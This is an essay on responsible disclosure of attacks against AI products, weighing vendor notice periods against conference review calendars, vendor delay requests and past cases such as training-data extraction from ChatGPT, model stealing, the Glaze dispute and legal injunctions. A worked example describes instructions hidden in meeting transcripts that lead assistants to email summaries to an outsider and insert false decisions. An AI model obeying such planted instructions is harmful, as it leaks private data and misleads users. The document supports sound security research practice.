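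A report can be useful even when nobody can repair the problem directly. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train AI models, in which researchers found images of child sexual abuse. The dataset's creators took it offline, but companies had already trained models on it. Once those companies knew about the images, they could decide whether to retrain their models or accept the risk that the models would produce illegal images.

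People who work on jailbreaks disagree about how much a vendor can do. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, claims that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Kolter was less hopeful in 2023. Both can be right, because a vendor may be able to stop one jailbreak but not the next. This makes notice more useful for a specific prompt than for a method of generating prompts.

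On balance, authors should still give notice when their paper contains a working attack on a named product, even if the vendor excludes that type of flaw. Notice takes only an email, and they don't have to wait for a repair that the vendor has ruled out. The 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend is sensible for a product flaw, but a week or two is probably enough for an excluded jailbreak, because the vendor only needs time to block the wording and prepare a statement. Authors can skip the notice if they have merely tested published prompts on a new model, since the vendor has little to prepare for.

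### A short decision procedure

Authors can work through these questions for each result:

1. Can an attacker use it to harm the users or the vendor of a particular product? If so, report it to the vendor as soon as you have confirmed it.
2. If not, could anybody do something useful with the result before publication, such as filter the attack text or check your work?
3. Is the exact attack already public, or only the general type? You can usually skip notice for an attack that anyone can already look up.
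4. Who can act on it? If there are too many products to contact one by one, start with the companies that make the underlying models, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
5. Does the paper state whom you told and when, or why you told nobody?

Suppose a team hides instructions in transcripts of online meetings and asks AI assistants to summarise the transcripts. One company's hosted assistant obeys a hidden instruction to email the summary to an outsider. Assistants from five other companies can't send email, but they insert a false decision into the summary. An open-weight model also inserts a false decision. The team also gets its instructions past a filter that a university group had published as a defence.

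The email attack is a product flaw because it lets an outsider read a private meeting. The team should send the vendor the transcript and a recording on the day it confirms the result, without waiting to finish the other tests. The vendor can stop the leak by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything, even if the model continues to obey hidden instructions.

The false summaries come from a general technique, but they could still mislead someone who missed the meeting. The team should write to all five companies on the same day. It should leave the email attack out of these reports, since that attack affects only the first vendor and is still unfixed. If one company's policy excludes misleading output, the team can still send it the report, with a publication date that doesn't depend on a fix.

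For the open-weight model, the team should ask the developer for a private contact and send the transcript there. If nobody replies within two weeks, the team can publish, because waiting longer won't protect the copies that people have already downloaded. The team should send the university group the attack code and a deadline for pointing out mistakes.

The team also tried ten jailbreaks from a public list on the first company's assistant, and three still work. It doesn't need to report these three, but it is already writing to that company about the email flaw and can mention them in a sentence.

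## Fitting vendor notice into a paper's review calendar

Authors who notify a vendor usually promise to wait a fixed number of days before publishing, but conferences review papers on their own calendars. At both USENIX Security and IEEE S&P in 2026, a 90-day window that started at submission ended before authors knew whether their paper had been accepted. They could publish a preprint while reviewers were still deciding, or wait for the conference and leave the product's users uninformed for longer.

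### Where the 90 days end

The dates below come from the calls for papers of USENIX and IEEE. Each window starts on the submission date.

| | USENIX, cycle 1 | USENIX, cycle 2 | S&P, cycle 1 | S&P, cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 26 August 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 June 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Early rejections | 7 October 2025 | 17 March 2026 | 21 July 2025 | 19 January 2026 |
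| Rebuttal period | 6–13 November 2025 | 16–23 April 2026 | 18–29 August 2025 | 12–23 February 2026 |
| 90-day window ends | 24 November 2025 | 6 May 2026 | 3 September 2025 | 11 February 2026 |
| Decision | 4 December 2025 | 14 May 2026 | 9 September 2025 | 9 March 2026 |
| Final version due | 15 January 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 17 October 2025 | 17 April 2026 |
| Paper online | After 15 January 2026 | 12 August 2026 | About 17 October 2025 | About 17 April 2026 |
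| Days from submission to publication | 142 or more | 188 | About 134 | About 155 |

The window ended ten days before the decision in the first USENIX cycle and eight days before it in the second. At S&P, the gap was six days in the first cycle and 26 in the second.

Waiting a week or so for a decision would do little harm, but accepted papers don't go online right away. Authors in the second USENIX cycle who held their result for the symposium added 98 days to the original 90, more than doubling the vendor's time. In the first cycle, the extra wait was at least 52 days. It may have been closer to 80, because USENIX took embargo requests for those papers until 12 February and presumably didn't publish any before it knew which ones to hold back.

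A shorter window makes the mismatch worse. At USENIX, giving the vendor 45 days from submission would have meant the window ended three to five days after the early rejections, when the remaining authors knew only that their paper was still under review. A 30-day window, which Project Zero plans to adopt in 2028, would have ended before the first rejections in all four cycles.

Authors can avoid most of this by reporting the flaw well before they submit. To give a vendor the full 90 days, they had to report by 28 May 2025 for the first USENIX deadline or by 7 November for the second. USENIX's rule that authors should report flaws on discovery encourages this. The rule helps less with flaws found in the last weeks before a deadline, when teams are often still running experiments.

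### The latest permitted report at S&P

An IEEE S&P author who notified a vendor of a flaw at the rebuttal deadline of 17 February gave the vendor 59 days before the camera-ready deadline of 17 April. In the first cycle, those deadlines were only 53 days apart.

Ninety days from 17 February ended on 18 May, the first day of the symposium, so the rule would have given vendors the conventional notice period if papers had come out with the talks. But S&P publishes papers as soon as it has the final versions, about a month earlier. To give a vendor 90 days before 17 April, authors had to report the flaw by 17 January. That was two days before the early rejections, so authors who waited for the first-round result could no longer give the full 90 days.

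Fifty-nine days may be too short for an open-source library that other companies build into their own products, since each company also has to install the new version.

For IEEE S&P 2027, the committee will assign each paper one of two kinds of rebuttal, and authors who include new material in the non-interactive kind face immediate rejection. This complicates matters for authors who told the vendor after submitting, because they will want to give reviewers the date of the report and the vendor's answer. It would be odd for S&P to penalise them for showing that they met its own deadline, but it would be safer to ask the chairs before adding the vendor's reply or any new test results.

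### Publishing a preprint or waiting for the venue

The strongest reason to publish a preprint on day 90 is that the authors told the vendor they would. If the date slips for a reason unrelated to the repair, a vendor that has spent three months working toward it will take the next researcher's deadline less seriously. Waiting for the review decision also makes the warning to users depend on a committee's judgment of the paper's novelty and writing, which are unrelated to the danger users face.

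Waiting until after review to post a preprint also has advantages. Reviewers may find a mistake that would have embarrassed the authors and alarmed the vendor's customers. A vendor with a difficult repair gets more time without having to ask for it. Reviewers also won't come across the authors' names on a preprint and learn whose paper they are judging.

The timing matters most at S&P. In its second 2026 cycle, the window ended on 11 February, the day before authors and reviewers began exchanging messages, so a preprint posted on time would have appeared just as reviewers returned to the paper. At USENIX, the window ended 11 to 13 days after the rebuttal period, when reviewers might still have been arguing about the result.

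A short public notice on day 90 can reduce the problem by giving the product's name, the harm and the steps users can take to protect themselves, while the method and measurements stay in the paper. This works well when the attack takes skill to rebuild, but even a brief description of a prompt injection may be enough for someone to copy it.

The timing of disclosure should probably depend on what the vendor has done. Authors can wait for the proceedings if the vendor has already fixed a hosted service, but its customers should hear about the flaw on day 90 if it has refused to change anything. Either way, authors should give the vendor a calendar date in the first report, because "when the paper comes out" could mean August, the following year or never.

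Some venues make submissions public during review, so submitting a paper there discloses the flaw. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has long posted anonymous submissions on OpenReview, a public website. Anonymity doesn't protect the product's users, because an attacker needs only the method. The vendor's notice period therefore has to end before the venue posts the submissions, and a vendor told on submission day may get almost no time. Conferences revise their rules every year, so authors should check the current call for papers before they upload an attack that still works.

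### Credit and anonymous review

A vendor that fixes a reported flaw often publishes an advisory thanking the finder by name. Reviewers at USENIX and S&P aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, but the advisory can reveal this. S&P's ban on full CVE identifiers makes the advisory harder to find, but a reviewer may still find it by searching for the flaw the paper describes, such as an assistant leaking emails through meeting transcripts.

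USENIX and S&P both accept some loss of anonymity so that authors can warn people. Both allow preprints, talks and vendor reports during review, but S&P is more cautious about public announcements. Its policy mentions disclosure only to vendors, asks authors not to advertise their results widely, and tells those with special circumstances to contact the chairs. An S&P author should therefore write to the chairs before warning users about an open flaw through the press.

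USENIX also asks authors to avoid announcements whose timing looks like an attempt to reveal their identity to reviewers. A date agreed with the vendor months earlier is good evidence against that suspicion. For example, an author who posts a preprint on 6 May can point to an email of 5 February that promised publication on that date.

Authors can also ask the vendor to publish its advisory on time but add their names after the decision. In the second USENIX cycle, they would have waited until 14 May for credit, and the delay would not have harmed users. In the paper, they can give the report date and summarise the vendor's reply without a case number or link. If reviewers want proof, authors can offer the emails to the chairs.

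Reporting a flaw can also create a conflict of interest. USENIX treats anyone who can identify the authors, for example from earlier conversations about the work, as conflicted. That includes an engineer who handles the report at the vendor and sits on the programme committee. S&P doesn't list this as a conflict, and for 2027 IEEE says that talking to somebody about a submission doesn't necessarily create one. At both venues, authors declare their conflicts when they register the paper, a week before the submission deadline. If they write to the vendor after that, they may have to tell the chairs that a reviewer has learned who they are.

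### When a reviewer works for the vendor

AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to judge attacks on AI products. The aggregator AI Scholar's page for S&P 2026, *2026 47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, lists more than a dozen reviewers affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, eight with Microsoft, four with Meta and one with OpenAI. Committees generally match papers to reviewers' expertise, so these reviewers are more likely to receive a paper about a chatbot than one about blockchains.

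Suppose a reviewer learns from an anonymous submission that their employer's product has a serious, unreported flaw. Kohno and colleagues (2023) use this dilemma in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* to show how two moral theories can lead to different answers. As Lent and colleagues retell it, a reviewer who cares most about consequences can justify telling the employer, because a fix would protect many users. A reviewer who puts duties and rights first can justify silence, because the authors submitted their work on the understanding that reviewers would keep it private.

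USENIX and S&P both restrict whom reviewers can tell about a submission, and neither makes an exception for a dangerous flaw. USENIX requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential and to read them only to evaluate them. S&P forbids committee members to share papers with anyone except outside reviewers whom the chairs have approved.

The effect on future submissions is another reason for reviewers to stay silent. If reviewers passed flaws to their employers, researchers would have reason not to submit their best attacks to committees with industry members, or to hide the product's name. The committee would then judge the work with less information, and some flaws might stay private for longer. This argument weakens as the danger grows, and it would be hard to defend saying nothing for three months about a flaw that was exposing medical records.

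A better option is for the reviewer to tell the programme chairs, who can ask the authors through the anonymous review site whether they have notified the vendor and, if not, why. The vendor then gets a report from the people who understand the attack, and the reviewer breaks no confidence. At S&P, authors whose papers reach the rebuttal should have told the vendor by then, so in the second 2026 cycle the flaw should have been kept from the vendor for at most 96 days after submission. At USENIX, not having told the vendor is already a reason to question the authors.

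Lent and colleagues suggest that the dilemma might never have arisen if the authors had planned to notify the vendor from the start. This is probably the best approach for authors, since the drawbacks of reporting early are small compared with the risk that a reviewer at the company reads about the flaw first.

A reviewer who works for the affected vendor can't forget the flaw, even if they tell nobody. They may later find it in their own tests, and no one could say whether they would have looked there otherwise. They may also judge the paper harshly because it embarrasses their employer, or generously because they don't want to seem biased. Neither venue lists working for the affected vendor as a conflict in itself, although S&P lets authors explain unusual conflicts to the chairs. It would be sensible for the chairs to give the paper to somebody else and consult the vendor's employee only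 on narrow factual questions, if at all. The committee would then lose a reviewer who could quickly tell a real flaw from a misunderstanding.

### Timelines from published attacks

Several teams that attacked commercial models have described when they told the vendors. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe a prompt that made ChatGPT stop answering like an assistant and reproduce text from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI 50 days later, on 30 August. They gave OpenAI 90 days, until 28 November, and released the paper that month, about 140 days after the discovery.

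The main risk came in the first 50 days. In early August, several other researchers independently found the same trick but didn't realise that the strange output was training data. Nasr and colleagues hadn't at first either, which may explain some of the delay. Under USENIX's 2026 rule, they would have had to justify waiting after they understood what they had found. The case also supports USENIX's reason for the rule, since other people nearly identified the flaw before OpenAI had heard of it.

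Nasr and colleagues published the paper at ICLR 2025, more than a year after the preprint. If they had waited until the conference to disclose the flaw, people who used ChatGPT for private data would have waited that much longer for a warning.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked much more closely with the vendors. Their attack worked out a model's final layer by sending many queries to its public interface, and it recovered that layer from two older OpenAI models for less than $20. The team's blog post of the same name dates the discovery of the method to 2020, more than three years before the paper came out in March 2024. Most of that time shouldn't count as a delay in reporting, because a method on its own isn't a flaw in a particular product.

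The paper gives the order of events in the disclosure but not the date of the first report, so we can't tell how many days' notice the vendors had. Carlini and colleagues told every service they knew to be vulnerable and sent advance copies to others that might be. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting the final layers of its models. OpenAI then confirmed that the method had worked, and the team deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper appeared. At OpenAI's request, the team left out the size of the GPT-3.5 models, but it published the sizes of three models that OpenAI had since retired.

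In this case, the paper's publication date depended on when the repairs were made. This was easier to arrange than usual because the authors included staff from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Waiting was still risky, since another group found the same vulnerability at about the same time.

More recently, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) kept to a fixed window although their attack still worked. In *Extracting books from production language models*, they got four companies' models to reproduce copyrighted books. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. The team found in August 2025 that its procedure worked and told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September, before finishing its experiments. All but xAI acknowledged the report.

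Ahmed and colleagues ended the window on 9 December, 91 days after the report. The procedure still worked on some of the systems. They published in January 2026, between 114 and 144 days after the report. On 29 November, they had noticed that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its app, but companies often replace old models, so this is weak evidence of a response to the report.

Some authors give vendors less time. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how to copy commercial embedding models, which turn text into numbers that software can compare. According to the paper, the researchers told Cohere and OpenAI a little over a month before posting their work. They kept the copied models and training code private but offered other researchers access on request. A month is easier to defend here than for a leak of users' data, because the main victim is the vendor's business.

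Nasr's and Ahmed's teams counted 90 days from the report, and Carlini's team waited for repairs. None of them describes a conference date as the vendor's deadline. Papers about attacks on models often appear first as preprints, which authors can post on any day. An academic venue therefore puts less pressure on the vendor's timetable than a Black Hat talk does, at least when authors are willing to publish before the acceptance decision. However, these are only a few cases from authors careful enough to describe what they did, and authors who simply wait for the proceedings are less likely to do so.

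### When the committee rejects the paper

Rejecting a paper doesn't change the flaw it describes, so it shouldn't change the vendor's deadline either. If the authors told a vendor on 5 February that they would publish on 6 May, they should still publish that day, even if they have to find another venue.

Researchers whose paper is rejected may be tempted to keep the result private until another committee accepts it, which can take months. A paper that USENIX rejected early, on 7 October 2025, could go to S&P on 13 November and appear the following April, 234 days after its first submission. A paper rejected on 4 December had missed that S&P deadline by three weeks, and USENIX's rules kept it out of the second cycle.

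Authors whom S&P rejected on 19 January 2026 had ten days to register for USENIX's second cycle. If USENIX accepted their paper, it came out on 12 August, 272 days after they first submitted it to S&P. Authors rejected on 9 March had missed that cycle and couldn't resubmit to S&P until 13 November, a year after their first submission. If S&P keeps a similar calendar, their paper would appear in April 2027, about 520 days after that first submission.

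A vendor whose deadline moved with the paper could therefore have between about eight months and nearly a year and a half to fix the flaw. Each new round of review also reveals the flaw to another set of reviewers, while the product's users remain uninformed even if the vendor still hasn't fixed it.

Waiting can also hurt the authors. By the time a second committee reads the paper, the vendor may have replaced the model, and reviewers may ask for new experiments on its successor. If the same attack works there, the vendor has already had notice and doesn't need another 90 days. If the authors had to change the attack substantially, they have probably found something new, and the vendor should get a new report and a new disclosure period.

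A rejection for being too similar to earlier papers doesn't cast doubt on the flaw. But if a reviewer shows that the attack fails under realistic conditions, the authors should tell the vendor that week, before its engineers spend more time on the report.

The hardest case is when the publication date promised to a vendor depended on a venue that then rejects the paper. Suppose the authors told the vendor in February that they would publish at USENIX Security on 12 August, and the committee rejected the paper on 14 May. Unless attackers start using the flaw, it is fairer to keep to 12 August and post a preprint that day, even though the authors could argue for publishing at once because 90 days had already passed. The vendor may have planned its repair for July around the August date.

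## When a vendor asks for a talk or paper to be delayed

A vendor that can't fix a flaw before a talk or paper comes out may ask the researcher to wait. Before answering, the researcher needs to know whether a fix is under way and has a date, who is at risk in the meantime, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether leaving out some details would protect users about as well as a delay.

### Deciding whether to wait

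A vendor might write that its update will ship on 18 September, that customers have to install it themselves and that a test version will be ready on 24 August. The researcher can use the test version to check whether the fix is on track. A vendor that writes only that it takes security seriously and needs more time has given no reason to expect a fix by the new date. If the vendor has said the behaviour is intended, there is no fix to wait for.

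In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) bases the decision whether to delay publication mainly on whether anyone can repair the damage. The developers of a web server can patch it for everyone at once, so he would give them time. If someone broke a widely used encryption method, attackers could read files they had already downloaded, and no patch would change that. He would publish quickly in that case, because waiting lets more people rely on the broken method.

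One of his own cases shows that the choices open to users also matter. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found that he could change other students' enrolment if they visited a web page he controlled. He kept the flaw private for four years. The people who had built the system had left the university, students couldn't stop using it, and no other university was likely to adopt it. A public warning would have helped attackers and almost nobody else. Most customers of an AI assistant have more choice, because they can switch off a feature or disconnect the assistant from their email.

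The chance that someone else finds the flaw grows with every extension. At an assumed rate of 0.5% a day, it reaches about 36% after 90 days and about 53% after 150. Nobody knows the daily rate for a given flaw, but it can be high, since other researchers independently found two of the three LangGraph flaws. A vendor can offer some reassurance about a hosted service if it has searched its logs and found no earlier attempts to exploit the flaw, but it usually has no such logs for software that runs on customers' machines.

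The table gives a reasonable starting point for common situations.

| Situation | Suggested answer |
|---|---|
| Hosted service, with a fix due a few days after the talk | Keep the date, but withhold the attack details until the fix is live |
| Customers must install a fix that has a firm date | Withhold the details until customers have had time to install it, or postpone if that won't protect them |
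| The vendor can't give a date | Keep the date and tell users how to protect themselves |
| The vendor says the behaviour is intended | Keep the date |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Warn users now and withhold the method |
| No fix can protect material already released | Publish soon, after a short check for mistakes |

### The arguments on each side

The vendor's best argument for delay is that keeping to the researcher's schedule will harm other people. A speaker who gives up an August slot loses publicity and perhaps a career opportunity, but if the talk goes ahead, an attacker could copy the mailbox of a customer who had no say in the date. USENIX's *Network Police Blotter*, an older magazine column, makes a similar argument against releasing attack tools. It lists the usual justifications, such as forcing vendors to write patches and users to install them, and objects that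 they ignore the harm to "third parties (usually average users)".

The vendor also knows things that the researcher doesn't, such as how many customers run an old version and which other features depend on the faulty code. A hurried patch may break those features, or close one route while showing attackers where to look for the next. Changes to AI products need testing on ordinary requests too, because a filter that blocks instructions hidden in calendar invitations may also block real invitations. The conference organisers chose the date without knowing any of this. If 60 more days would let most customers install a working update, the vendor can fairly say that keeping to an August date endangers people for the sake of a timetable.

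The researcher can reply that customers are already in danger. They can't switch off a faulty feature they don't know about, and the vendor can't promise that no attacker has found the flaw. The vendor also controls the pace of the repair, so if it can postpone publication whenever the repair is late, it can keep the flaw private for as long as it likes. Other vendors will then learn that they can miss deadlines without consequences.

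Publication also helps people with no connection to the vendor. For Carlini's first research paper, his team examined add-ons for the Chrome browser and found that more than half were open to attack. The add-ons' developers got time to fix the individual flaws, but the team still published because other developers would otherwise have made the same mistakes. Makers of AI agents are in much the same position, since many give a language model access to email, files and payments in similar ways.

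The vendor has the better case for delay when it has set a date for a fix that customers will need time to install, but not when it has no plan or could switch off the dangerous feature that day. Its case is especially weak if it has called the behaviour harmless and then claims that a talk about it would be too dangerous. In many other cases, the researcher can present or publish on schedule and withhold the details an attacker would need.

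### Delaying a paper

USENIX lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper until the first day of the symposium, 12 August 2026. It would otherwise have published papers from the first submission cycle after 15 January, so an embargo could delay them by up to 209 days. With an embargo, a paper submitted on 26 August 2025 could stay unpublished for 351 days.

First-cycle authors had to request an embargo by 12 February, four weeks after they sent in their final versions, so a vendor that first asked for more time in March was too late. Second-cycle authors could ask until 9 July, but an embargo gained them nothing because USENIX offers none beyond 12 August, the day it had already planned to publish all of their papers.

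An embargo holds back only the paper. USENIX lets authors disclose flaws publicly during review, so they can agree to an embargo and still warn the product's users on day 90.

Withdrawing the paper gives the vendor an open-ended delay, but authors lose that option early.

| Venue | Means of delay | Cut-off | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026, cycle 1 | Embargo | Request by 12 February 2026 | Publication on 12 August 2026 |
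| USENIX Security 2026, cycle 2 | Embargo | Request by 9 July 2026 | No change from 12 August 2026 |
| USENIX Security 2026, cycle 1 | Withdrawal | Before 6 November 2025 | No USENIX paper |
| USENIX Security 2026, cycle 2 | Withdrawal | Before 16 April 2026 | No USENIX paper |
| IEEE S&P 2025 and 2027 | Withdrawal | Before authors receive the reviews | No S&P paper |

The USENIX withdrawal cut-offs fell 72 and 70 days after submission. A vendor that received a report with a 90-day window on submission day still had almost three weeks left when the authors' chance to withdraw the paper ended. It might not yet have known it would need more time.

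The timing is worse at IEEE S&P, which lets authors wait until the rebuttal deadline to tell the vendor. Authors write the rebuttal after the reviews arrive, when they can no longer withdraw the paper, so a vendor told on the last permitted day hears too late to ask for a withdrawal. Authors who expect a difficult repair should report the flaw well before the reviews arrive.

These cut-offs probably exist to stop authors from withdrawing a paper after bad reviews and submitting it elsewhere. The organisers may be more flexible about an accepted paper that describes a dangerous flaw, but neither call gives a procedure for delaying one after these dates. Authors should ask the chairs before they promise the vendor anything.

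For its 2025 symposium, IEEE S&P told authors to consider a disclosure window of more than 90 days only in exceptional situations. Its example was a vendor with convincing evidence that the flaw was previously unknown and that fully rolling out a fix needed more time. A vendor can document its rollout fairly easily but can hardly prove that no attacker knew about the flaw. Taken literally, the example would rule out a longer window for many slow repairs, including some where a delay would help users.

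For 2027, the chairs decide whether to allow a longer window, still only in exceptional situations, and S&P no longer gives an example of one. The sentence on longer windows now follows the rule on telling vendors by the rebuttal, so it may be more about authors who report late than vendors who fix flaws late. An author whose vendor has asked for a delay has less guidance than in 2025 and needs a written answer from the chairs.

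Leaving out details is easier to arrange than a delay, and USENIX already has an exception for dangerous attack code, but authors have to plan for it. At S&P, they can't change a title or abstract after registering the paper, so a team that may need to keep the product anonymous should leave its name out of the title from the start.

### Changing a talk

A speaker can usually change the slides until shortly before the event. For an attack on an AI assistant, the details to remove are the attack's exact wording, the place where the attacker plants it and the steps that get it past the vendor's filter. The audience can still hear what the attacker gains and how to reduce the risk. The speaker has to check screenshots, video frames and linked files too, since one readable frame may contain the whole attack. The edits haven't worked if a colleague can rebuild the attack from the slides in an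 afternoon.

The speaker can also replace the live demonstration, either by building a small assistant with the same weakness and attacking that, or by showing an earlier attack that the vendor has already fixed. The audience then has to trust that the real product is vulnerable. A vendor that wants the live demonstration removed can help by confirming the flaw in writing and letting the speaker quote the confirmation.

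Speakers at hacker conferences have long withheld tools. CGISecurity's *JavaScript bug hunting tool demonstrated, and ethical release of POC code* (2007) describes a talk at the ShmooCon conference about Jikto, a tool that could make a web user's computer silently search public websites for flaws. The speaker, Hoffman, demonstrated Jikto but did not release it, because his employer, SPI Dynamics, had changed its mind about the risk of misuse. His own managers made that decision, but a speaker could agree to the same compromise with a vendor.

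Withdrawing the talk hurts the speaker more than any other option and may protect users less than the vendor expects. If the abstract is already online, removing it suddenly suggests that the flaw is serious and unfixed. Replacing the talk with one on a related subject attracts less attention, but the organisers have to agree and need time to review the new talk.

### What is known about requests in AI cases

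It is hard to find an AI case from 2024 to 2026 in which both sides describe a vendor's request to postpone a scheduled talk or paper. In the nearest examples, Google asked for and got 90 days to deal with the calendar attacks, and Carlini's team left out the size of some models at OpenAI's request.

Carlini says that in the OpenAI case, another researcher published the same attack a week after his team did. If OpenAI had still been working on a fix and had persuaded the team to wait a month, the attack would have become public during that month anyway.

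The lack of documented requests is weak evidence of how many vendors make them. A vendor has no reason to announce that it needed more time, and a researcher who agreed may mention only the final publication date. Some bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for reports, also restrict what those researchers can say. When a vendor gets a delay and ships the fix, outsiders see an ordinary disclosure that took a little longer. Most requests that become public ended in a quarrel or in court, so they probably make vendors and researchers look more hostile than they usually are.

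Researchers could improve the record by adding two lines to the timelines they already publish. One would give the date the vendor asked for a delay and how many extra days it wanted, and the other would give the answer and the reason for it.

### The dispute over Glaze

The best-documented disagreement about waiting for an AI fix concerns Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago. People can train an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style. Glaze makes barely noticeable changes to an artist's pictures before they go online, so that a model trained on the pictures learns a different style.

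*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Carlini was a coauthor. The team took work by ten artists, protected it with each tool and tried four ways of removing the protection. The simplest added random noise to the pictures. A more effective method, noisy upscaling, added noise and then used an existing AI model to restore and enlarge the picture, which removed much of the protection along with the noise.

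For each artist, the team trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures. It then paid online workers to compare the results with images from a generator trained on unprotected pictures by the same artist. From the workers' answers, Hönig and colleagues concluded that forgers could easily get around all three tools. The team used online workers because most of the artists it approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' limits. It argued that ordinary viewers still matter because they may be the people who buy art.

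Hönig and colleagues told the developers of all three tools before publication. Carlini writes that the Glaze team received a draft to check for errors, but that waiting for a patch made no sense. Once an artist posts a protected picture, anyone can download a copy and keep it until somebody discovers how to remove the protection. A later version of Glaze can't change that copy. With each day of delay, more artists would post pictures with protection that the researchers already knew how to remove.

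The Glaze team thanked the researchers for their advance notice and confirmed some of their results. It reported that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but often damaged the picture, especially faces and textured art. The team quickly released an adjusted version, 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues acknowledge protects against the specific attacks in their paper.

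Neither side's account mentions a request to delay the paper. The two sides disagreed about whether imperfect protection is worth offering. Hönig and colleagues thought the tools gave artists a false sense of security. The Glaze team read the paper as saying that a tool somebody may later break is worse than no tool. The team compared Glaze to spam filters and virus scanners, which help people although attackers keep finding ways past them, and said artists understood that they would have to update Glaze and protect their pictures again. The team already warned on its main page that Glaze was "not a permanent solution".

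Ben Zhao, who leads the Glaze team, criticised Carlini on a public chat server with 15,000 members, and Carlini replied with his post on 24 June 2024. The post therefore gives one side of a personal quarrel, although its technical points match the paper.

Carlini is mostly right on the narrow question of timing. If 1,000 artists each posted two protected pictures a week, a 60-day delay would add about 17,000 pictures that no later update could protect. Comparing Glaze to a spam filter doesn't answer this, because an updated filter protects the mailbox from that day on, but protecting a picture again does nothing to copies that forgers already have.

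But he goes too far in calling immediate publication "strictly better". When an attack is published, forgers learn about it as well as artists, and some forgers would not have thought of it themselves. A delay of a few days, until artists could download version 2.1, would have put few more pictures at risk and let artists update on the day they heard the news. But the attack used standard tools, and even a forger with little skill might have found it, so there was little reason to wait for months.

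A short delay could also have improved the fix. The Glaze team first tested version 2.1 against its own recreation of the attack. When the researchers shared their code, the team found that the original attack produced better pictures than the recreation. If the team had received the code a week earlier, it could have tested the update against the original before release. Researchers who plan to give a vendor only a few days' notice should therefore send working code with the report.

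A year later, another team took a similar view of secrecy. On 23 June, the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) announced LightShed, an attack on Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. In tests, LightShed recognised pictures protected by NightShade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the protection. The researchers were not due to present the work at USENIX Security until August, but the university says they hoped publicity would alert artists to the tools' weaknesses.

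### When a request becomes a legal threat

Three older disputes over talks or papers with fixed dates, none involving AI, show what can happen when the two sides stop negotiating.

In July 2005, Michael Lynn was due to speak at Black Hat in Las Vegas about attacking Cisco's routers, which direct much of the traffic on the internet. His employer, Internet Security Systems, had supported the work but agreed with Cisco to stop the talk. Cisco sent people to tear his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway on 27 July. Cisco and his former employer went to federal court in California the same day. On 28 July, Lynn and Black Hat accepted a permanent injunction that barred him from presenting the material again. Copies of the slides still spread online.

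Cisco had fixed the particular flaw that April, but the talk was still alarming because it showed more broadly that an attacker could run their own code on a Cisco router, which many engineers had thought impractical. A vendor may have the same worry about a talk on a general way to mislead AI agents, even after blocking the example on the slides.

Three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found ways to get free rides on Boston's transit system and planned to present them at DEF CON on Sunday 10 August 2008. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued on Friday 8 August. The next day, a federal judge ordered the students not to release information that would materially help anyone defeat the fare system, and they cancelled the talk.

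The order did little to keep the work secret. The organisers had already given attendees the slides on a disc, and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to its public court filings. The authority asked for a five-month ban while it worked on the system, but on 19 August a second judge refused to extend the order. He thought the federal computer-crime law probably didn't apply to giving a talk. The authority dropped the case later that year, and the students agreed to help it improve the system.

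The students won in court, but nine days after their scheduled DEF CON talk. A vendor can stop a talk with a short-term emergency order, which a judge may grant before hearing much from the speaker. A speaker who faces such an order in the last week before an event does not have time to contest it, unlike an author whose paper is due online in four months. The transit authority had learned the details only days before the conference, and earlier notice would have left more time to agree on what to omit from the talk.

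The Volkswagen dispute lasted much longer. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands had broken Megamos Crypto, a car-key system meant to stop thieves from starting the engine. They told the chip's maker in November 2012, about nine months before they were due to present their paper at USENIX Security in August 2013. Volkswagen wanted them to publish it without the secret algorithm. They refused, arguing that other researchers needed the algorithm to check the work.

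On 25 June 2013, in *Volkswagen v Garcia*, the High Court in London issued a temporary injunction against publishing the algorithm. The researchers had worked it out from software that anyone could buy online, but the judge accepted that the software's makers might have obtained the algorithm improperly. He recognised the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The two sides eventually settled, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2015, two years after the original date, with one sentence removed.

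That is a long delay for one sentence, although the two years may have given carmakers time to change new models. If both sides had agreed in the spring of 2013 on what to remove, they might have avoided the trouble. A vendor that asks only for specific omissions is more likely to get them. The case also shows that nine months' notice to a supplier doesn't help much if the company that sells the product learns of the flaw late. Researchers who report a flaw in an AI model should ask whether the firms that build products on it have also been told.

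Some of this applies directly to AI products, because employers can still press their staff to cancel a talk and emergency orders can outlast a conference. Once public, an attack that fits in one paragraph is even harder to withdraw than a set of slides.

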